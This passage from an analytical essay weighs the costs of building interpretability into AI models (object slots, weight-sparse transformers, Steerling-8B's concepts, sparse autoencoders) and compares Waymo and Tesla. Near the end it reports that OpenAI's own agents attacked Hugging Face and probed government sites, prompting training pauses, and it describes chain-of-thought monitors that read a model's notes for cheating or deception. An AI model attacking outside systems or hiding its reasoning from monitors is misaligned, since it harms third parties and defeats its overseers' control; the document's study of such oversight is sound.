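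Both measures are incomplete. A full comparison would count training, inference, engineering work, and any tasks the model can no longer do. A design can do better on one of these and worse on another. On Push-T, for example, planning with C-JEPA's slots was 8.6 times as fast as planning with dense features, but the slot encoder needed extra training.

The system has to run often enough for the time it saves to exceed the time spent training it. C-JEPA saved about 102 seconds per attempt. If its slot encoder had taken 24 hours to train on the same processor, a figure chosen only for illustration, the time saved would have matched the training time after about 850 attempts. A factory robot would reach that number quickly, but a researcher running one experiment might not.

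### How readable and editable slots are

With slots, someone can identify which object a vector represents, but not which of its numbers store the object's colour or position. Mansouri and colleagues wanted to describe each object with as few as two numbers, its coordinates, and had to train another projection to extract them from much larger slots. Their method uses the same function for every object, so a pair of images in which one object moves helps the model learn to extract every object's position.

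Even without that training, a slot may be roughly a sum of one vector per property. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) took two images that differed only in one property of one object, such as a ball turning from red to blue, and subtracted the object's slot in one image from its slot in the other. They then did the same for another object in another image. If slots are exactly such sums, the two differences should point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.

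For Slot Attention on the easiest dataset, the similarity was 0.66, compared with 0.22 for changes to different properties. Even at 0.66, the two directions are about 49 degrees apart. On MOVi-C, with a slot model that uses a pretrained diffusion decoder, the figures were only 0.22 and 0.10. Gandhi and colleagues attribute these low figures to slots that split or merged objects.

These directions can also be used to edit images. When the researchers added the red-to-blue difference to another object's slot and decoded the result, that object changed colour in the examples they show. But finding the direction requires two images that differ in only one property.

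Another approach, used in *Neural Systematic Binder* (2022), is to divide each slot into $M$ blocks of $d$ numbers each. Each block should hold at most one property, and no property should be spread across several blocks. For example, if colour occupied the first block and shape the second, exchanging the first blocks of two objects would swap their colours.

LinSlot learns such blocks from existing slots, and Gandhi and colleagues score them on three scales where 1 is perfect. In experiments comparing training choices, the standard version scored 0.97 for disentanglement (each block concerns one property), 0.73 for completeness (each property sits in one block) and 0.96 for how well the blocks predict the properties. The lower completeness score matters for editing, because changing an object's colour in one block may leave part of the old colour in another. Training slots and blocks together,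 instead of training the slots first, lowered disentanglement to 0.85 and completeness to 0.60.

The block experiments used only synthetic scenes of simple solids, and LinSlot doesn't explicitly represent the background or lighting. The blocks are also unlabeled, so a person has to work out what each one stores. Singh and colleagues' test of which slots influence answers suggests that even a readable slot may have little effect on a system's answers.

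Learned causal variables would be more useful to edit, because each should control one real quantity. The evidence that researchers can learn them from camera images is weak. In the light tunnel, Contrastive CRL's outputs tracked the true inputs so poorly that changing one output would not reliably correspond to changing one light or filter.

### Reading an unstructured model afterwards

A developer can avoid any tax on training by leaving the model unstructured and interpreting it later. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

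$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, or feature, and nearly all the weights $z_j$ are zero for any one input. Researchers try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features when those features are already known. They created artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed most of the rare ones, which would be a serious problem for anyone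 looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered only 3. Both kinds of result can occur with reasonably good reconstruction, so low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that a dictionary is right.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, whose true features are unknown. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one component stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. For editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The usual scores therefore aren't enough to show that training found the model's real features. The result doesn't mean that trained features are random, because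 the rest of each autoencoder still learned from data.

The evidence for slots isn't directly comparable to the evidence for sparse autoencoders. Gandhi and colleagues scored LinSlot on synthetic scenes with known properties, while researchers often apply sparse autoencoders to large language models, where the true features aren't known. A fair test would apply both methods to the same pretrained image features and use each to make the same edits, but neither study does this.

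### Weight-sparse transformers

The closest measurements of what models lose when interpretability is built in come from two language-model designs, neither of which is object-centric or causal. The design that loses more is a transformer with limited connections, which OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

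To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target, replacing each removed unit's output with its average. The remaining part of the network was the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on code.

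The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

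Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. The researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because the circuits looked simple, and understanding each one still took about a day of a researcher's time.

At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the size limit and the extra compute as problems.

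Later work has looked at single weights instead of whole circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, which isn't true of the weights in dense models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for "double quote" to "single quote" and used the bridges to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. With this method, a developer could keep using the efficient dense model and train the sparse one only to explain it. So far, the researchers have tried it on a four-layer model and two simple tasks.

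### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs builds named concepts, rather than sparse connections, into its language models. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model that can trace its output to the prompt, to concepts people can understand, and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues that interpretability need not reduce capability.

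Steerling-8B splits the transformer's final vector into three parts before choosing a token (a word or piece of a word). The score for token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output vector for that token. The part $\hat{k}$ combines more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, $\hat{u}$ combines concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the parts add up, anyone can calculate how much a given concept raised or lowered the score.

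*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes 87.6% of the size of these contributions to concepts. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction depends on named concepts. Removing $\varepsilon$ would have raised the figure to 100% automatically, but the developers kept $\varepsilon$ because the loss of capability was too large, so they did face a trade-off on this choice at least.

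Madsen and colleagues say that the concept module adds a small offset that stays fixed as models scale. To test this, they trained two types of language model with and without the module. With the module, the fitted loss exponent rose from 0.060 to 0.070 for the standard type, which generates one token at a time, and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the type Steerling-8B uses, which fills in masked tokens. Taken at face value, these results mean that models with the module improve faster with scale, so the offset should shrink.

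There are good reasons to doubt the exponents. The concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so it handicaps the smallest models most and makes the curve look steeper, as the developers acknowledge. The budgets for the concept models also covered only a 31-fold range, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of them. A simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B and a curve with a floor predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72.

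The developers compared the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with six models from other organisations, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged 57.8%. That is a respectable result given how much less compute it used. But the models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concept module lowers performance. Comparing Steerling-8B with a model of the same size, trained on the same data without the module, would give a much better estimate.

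The extra computation may well be modest, but the developers did substantial engineering, including building a system to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts. Guide Labs says the model can't run directly in the standard Transformers library because its architecture is custom, and that the public release doesn't directly support tracing outputs to training data.

The developers had to add special training to make the concepts usable as controls. After the main training run, about a third of concepts never activated when the developers tried to steer the model towards them. After the special training, steering scored 1.15 out of 2 on a measure combining fluency with the presence of the concept. Simply naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

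An independent test was less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed attention. It detected 51 of them. On the physician-written cases, the researchers then tried to correct its mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but turned 25 of 47 correct detections into misses. Changing random concepts fixed 26 missed hazards and turned 29 correct detections into misses, a difference that was not statistically significant.

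This is poor evidence for control through concepts, but it doesn't rule out such control. Basu and colleagues overwrote concept activations, whereas Guide Labs' method adds a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors across several layers. Basu and colleagues also describe the concepts as medical, although Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. The baseline answers were randomly sampled, so some might have changed without any steering.

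The same researchers tried interpreting an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, after training. A linear probe on its internal vectors ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, yet the model's answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards. Steering with a sparse autoencoder changed no answers, but they had trained theirs on only about 63,000 tokens, while Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million. Adding a single direction calculated from the model's correct and missed cases worked better. The model then caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed but lost 4 of the 65 it had detected.

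In this test, the unstructured model was easier to correct than the one with built-in concepts, although three-quarters of its misses remained. Being able to read a variable through a probe or a labelled concept didn't ensure that changing it would correct the answer.

### Measurements for each part of the tax

The designs below buy different kinds of interpretability, so their costs are not prices for the same thing.

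| Part of the tax | Best available measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Performance at equal compute | Loss curves with and without Steerling's concept module, at budgets of roughly $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs | Matching curves for slots and causal variables |
| Training compute at equal performance | 100–1,000 times more for weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Any figure for slots; for CausalRM, only a 5% longer training time at equal size |
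| Inference | 8.6 times faster planning with C-JEPA's slots on Push-T, at slightly lower success; 100–1,000 times more compute for weight-sparse transformers | Slots in crowded scenes or in a very large model |
| Engineering effort | About one researcher-day per weight-sparse circuit; concept labels for over a trillion tokens for Steerling-8B | A total in working hours or money for any of these designs |
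| Lost generality | DINOv2 slots 0.8 to 9.9 points behind dense features on six vision-language benchmarks | A test of one slot-based model across photographs, documents and code |

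## Whether frontier developers would adopt structured models

The main argument against adoption is competitive. If a structured model needs $m$ times as much compute as an unstructured one for the same performance, its developer must outspend its rivals on every new model or offer a weaker one. Suppose the compute behind leading models grows $g$-fold each year. A developer that pays the tax from the same budget as its rivals will reach their performance late by

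$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

If $g = 4$, a round number for illustration, a multiplier of 1.18 means a delay of about six weeks, 2.3 means seven months, and 100 means more than three years. The delay never goes away, and it grows if the structured model also improves more slowly with compute.

Frontier developers will therefore adopt structured models only if the overhead is small enough to ignore, a commercial benefit outweighs it, a rule binds every competitor, or customers will pay for assurance. Some designs could meet the first condition. CausalRM added about 5% to training time, and a slot module can be added to a frozen encoder without changing it. Weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times the compute, would be far too expensive for a frontier developer.

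### What developers disclose

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta uses slots or causal constraints in a deployed model. A company that never mentions slots may have rejected them, never tried them or kept them secret. Published research doesn't settle this either. For example, OpenAI researchers built the weight-sparse transformers, but only as small experimental models.

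Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has raised $1.03 billion in seed funding for his new company, AMI Labs, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI Labs says it is developing world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data, ignore unpredictable details and make predictions within those representations. Its statement does not mention slots or a division into objects.

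In a conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a "causal world model" that could help treat patients or control industrial processes. AMI Labs' statement describes models that predict the consequences of actions, but such prediction doesn't require a designer to specify causal variables. LeCun, Klindt and Balestriero also proved a theorem showing that hidden variables can be recovered without slots. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) points out that the theorem's implications for data collection apply to AMI Labs too.

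AMI Labs' funding therefore shows that investors will back an alternative to language models, but not that they will fund slot-based models. The company also hasn't faced much commercial pressure yet. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors and the press to expect fundamental research first, not a product within three months.

LeCun's approach may also deliver some of the savings that advocates expect from slots. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* describes VL-JEPA, a vision-language model with 1.6 billion parameters that he and colleagues published in December 2025. VL-JEPA reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. If predicting abstract representations makes models cheaper to run, developers have less reason to add object slots to cut costs.

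### What the objects would be in language

Frontier models work mainly with language and code, so their developers would first have to decide what the parts of a structured model should represent. For the sentence "Anna told Maria that her lamp was too bright for the office," a model could have one part each for Anna, Maria, the lamp and the office. But the sentence also describes a complaint, and "her" could refer to either woman. Someone summarising an office dispute needs to track the complaint, while someone returning the lamp needs to know who owns it. The useful division depends on the task, as it did for the robots handling laundry.

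Code is a better candidate because a compiler divides a program into functions and variables by exact rules, so a designer could use those units instead of hoping that a network learns them. But many bugs come from how several functions interact, and a separate vector for each function wouldn't necessarily reveal the interaction.

LeCun regards language as a compressed, discrete representation of knowledge, while video contains many details that a model wastes capacity on reconstructing (Litman, 2026, *The Annotated JEPA*). AMI Labs accepts that models trained to predict the next piece of data have been "astonishingly successful" with language. The difference between language and video probably also weakens the case for slots in text. On Push-T, a few slots could replace 196 patch vectors because most of the patches showed a plain background. A sentence contains much less that can be discarded,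 although a long novel about a dozen characters might be easier to process with one vector per character.

Two designs already divide a language model's vectors into parts, but neither divides them into objects. Steerling-8B uses labelled concepts, which resemble a property such as "red" more than an individual thing such as the ball on the table. If a contract has two landlords, both could activate the concept "landlord", and that alone wouldn't show which of them owes the deposit. CausalRM's two vectors don't stand for individual things either. These designs show that developers can add some structure to language models, but they don't provide a definition for text equivalent to "one slot per object" for a simple scene.

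Frontier models also process images, where the units are clearer. A developer could use slots for a robot's camera and leave the language model unchanged. But the evidence so far gives developers little reason to use slots for general questions about photographs, since slots performed worse than dense features in Singh and colleagues' tests.

### Waymo's objects and Tesla's single network

Self-driving cars are the closest commercial precedent, because a car must deal with separate objects that move and can collide. Waymo and Tesla both began with systems made of many hand-designed parts and have moved towards large networks trained on driving data, but Waymo has kept an explicit list of objects.

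Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three parts:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. It produces objects along with learned vectors.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can suggest another route even when the lane is clear.
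3. A world decoder uses both sets of information to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.

During training, error signals pass back through the whole model, so the encoder can learn to provide the information the decoder needs. The model also keeps representations of objects, their attributes and road map elements alongside the learned vectors, and Waymo gives three reasons for this.

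The first is safety checking while the car drives. A program can easily apply a rule about keeping clear of cyclists if it has a cyclist's position, but not if it has only a grid of unlabelled numbers. Waymo uses a separate AI-based layer to check every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. The world decoder also produces signals for this check, so if the main model misses an object, the checker might miss it too.

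Waymo's second reason is simulation. Its simulator can generate synthetic camera and lidar data from a compact description of the scene, which makes large numbers of test drives affordable. The third reason is feedback for training and evaluation. For instance, if a simulation records where each car is, a program can detect a collision and penalise the model for it.

Simulation and feedback would be useful even if no engineer tried to understand the network. Waymo's system is therefore good evidence for the second condition, a commercial benefit that can cover the cost of structure. It is also easier to justify spending on that benefit than on interpretability alone.

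Waymo's engineers choose to divide the scene into objects, but they don't choose everything the model records about each one. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, says that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". The article suggests that Waymo uses a method like the one in its 2024 paper on MoST, which learns a vector for each object. A pedestrian's vector might then encode the position of their arms and legs without anyone having listed those properties. Such a vector resembles a slot, but Waymo doesn't describe slots competing to reconstruct a scene, and lidar gives its system much better information about where objects are than a photograph does.

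Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company also used explicit modules because they were much easier to debug. It later replaced them with one network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Elluswamy gives his reasons in a post reproduced in the blog essay *Introduction*. He says the values involved in driving are hard to write down. For example, a driver may briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle blocking their own. He thinks a network can learn this choice more easily from examples than from rules. He also says designers can't clearly define what perception should pass on to planning, and he cites rare situations, predictable computing time and the bitter lesson.

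The two companies' stated choices compare as follows:

| Issue | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Information passed to planning | Learned vectors plus explicit objects and road elements | Learned within one network, because the boundary is hard to define |
| Rare situations | A vision-language model helps interpret them | Driving data from a very large fleet |
| Fast reactions | A dedicated sensor encoder | Uniform computation with a predictable delay |
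| Safety checks | An independent layer checks planned paths | Simulated tests and tools that reconstruct the scene |
| Scaling | A few large models, with objects retained | One network |

Waymo and Tesla disagree less than their slogans suggest. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also favours fewer, larger models and calls for replacing "brittle human priors" with data. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a network, not how many parts the network has. Waymo can therefore claim one of Tesla's main advantages, training every part for the final driving task, while still representing objects explicitly.

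Tesla also needs interpretability. Notes on Elluswamy's slides in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges of going directly from pixels to control. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* says that Tesla built tools to inspect and test its network, including one that reconstructs a 3D scene in milliseconds. Tesla has thus moved some of the work of making its system interpretable from the architecture to separate tools.

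It is hard to tell from results which company is right. In *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers, depending on the type of crash, over more than 170 million miles to the end of 2025. His slides still list objects among the encoder's outputs. But Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, so the crash figures can't show how much the objects contribute. Tesla relies on cameras. Its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, entered service in Austin in September 2026, and by September 22 the company had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas, according to TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*. A useful experiment would test the same car with and without explicit objects, keeping its sensors and training data fixed.

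### Whether customers or rules would demand objects

Waymo argues that a system must be demonstrably safe, which gives it a reason to accept some extra complexity. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, as saying that pure end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios adds that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo, because it has a long record of testing. A company that already has a structured system could gain from a rule that requires its competitors to build one.

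A rule requiring evidence of safety wouldn't necessarily lead companies to adopt slot-based models, because a company with a single network can try to supply that evidence through road tests, simulations or a separate checker. Only a rule about internal representations would give structured models a direct advantage, and regulators would have to know which representations improve safety.

Public pressure can also encourage disclosure. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 post about its architecture as another attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. This shows that Waymo thought an explanation would help its reputation, but not that passengers would pay a higher fare for a car that represents objects explicitly. A low crash rate may reassure them more.

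Customers who want explanations can also get them from other designs. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) changes a driving network so that it learns more varied feature maps, which its developers say makes the network easier to interpret. Daws (2026) reports in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* that researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional have built a system that explains a car's decisions in real time. An explanation may not reveal the real cause of a decision, but buyers who ask only for explanations give developers little reason to adopt slots.

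A driving model can be compact without representing objects. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of learned vectors, called register tokens, to a pretrained vision transformer. These tokens compress the features from several cameras, and the researchers report much less computation without a loss of accuracy. Part of the system scores each possible path for qualities such as safety and efficiency, so a person can see why it chose one path even though its internal vectors don't stand for separate objects. Waymo's stronger reasons for representing objects are therefore the checks and simulations that require each object's location.

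### OpenAI's monitorability tax

OpenAI has publicly discussed accepting trade-offs to make its models easier to oversee. Its reasoning models write a chain of thought, or working notes, before they answer. A second model can read these notes for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well such a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, using 13 kinds of test in 24 environments. In almost every setting, reading the notes worked much better than looking only at the model's actions and answers.

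OpenAI pretrained models using amounts of compute that spanned a hundredfold range, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its behaviour was easier to predict from its written reasoning.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for either the extra money or the lost performance that comes with choosing a model that is easier to monitor. Suppose a large model scores 70 on a test at one cent per answer, and a small model that is easier to monitor needs three cents of reasoning to reach the same score. A developer who chooses the small model pays two cents more per answer for equal performance. If the large model would score 73 at three cents per answer, the developer also gets a score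 three points lower for the same money.

OpenAI says that accepting such a tax "may become necessary" as developers deploy more capable models where more is at stake. This shows willingness in principle but isn't a commitment. The measurements are also preliminary, because OpenAI trained each model only once and didn't count the time users would spend waiting for longer answers.

This penalty would be easier to accept than the penalty of a new architecture. A developer could use the smaller, more verbose model for a risky task and the larger one for everything else, then reverse that choice the next day. With a structured model, the developer has to commit to the architecture before training and may incur the penalty on every task.

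Chain-of-thought monitoring also competes with built-in structure for funding. It works with existing language models and doesn't require anyone to define objects in text. OpenAI regards it as a complement to studying a model's internal workings, not a replacement. But a developer that can already get useful information from a model's chain of thought has less reason to build slots or causal variables into it.

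### What the 2026 pauses cost

In 2026, leading developers accepted delays by pausing some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which ended on August 28. Both followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training again in September and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments.

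These decisions show that a developer will give up some progress after a serious incident, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a permanent need for extra compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, losing two full weeks is like needing about 5% more compute for one generation of models, which a developer can make up for by spending more once. An architecture that always needs 5% more compute would require that extra spending for every later model, and might make every answer more expensive too.

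Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that makes a temporary delay depend on its lead would presumably be even more reluctant to accept a permanent disadvantage on its own. Still, Anthropic's pause in the summer came after this change, so the new policy hasn't stopped it from accepting delays.

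### Cheap to add and easy to remove

On a hopeful reading, developers can adopt structured models without rebuilding everything. Waymo combines objects with learned vectors in a model that trains as a whole, and slots can similarly be added on top of a pretrained encoder. A developer could add such a module for robotics, where knowing an object's position helps with planning and safety checks, and keep a general model for language. It would only need to believe that the module's benefits on those tasks justify adding it.

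The same flexibility also supports a pessimistic view of structured models. Understanding AI notes that Waymo could remove its sensor fusion module if it stopped adding much value, leaving a system like Tesla's or Wayve's. Waymo currently needs the module partly because vision-language models are slow and judge positions poorly. If general models overcome those weaknesses, competition will push Waymo to simplify.

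If Waymo removed explicit objects, it would have to find another way to check paths, run simulations that need little compute, and produce feedback for training. Waymo is therefore more likely to keep explicit objects than a developer is to keep a slot module whose only purpose is to make a network easier to inspect. The developer could delete that module when budgets tighten without breaking anything its customers use.

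Language-model developers have no comparable reason to keep slots today. That could change if chains of thought became less informative. In two large reinforcement-learning runs at OpenAI, more training didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, but OpenAI warns that much larger runs might. A developer that could no longer rely on a model's written reasoning would have more reason to build in internal parts that people can read, provided someone had worked out what those parts should be.
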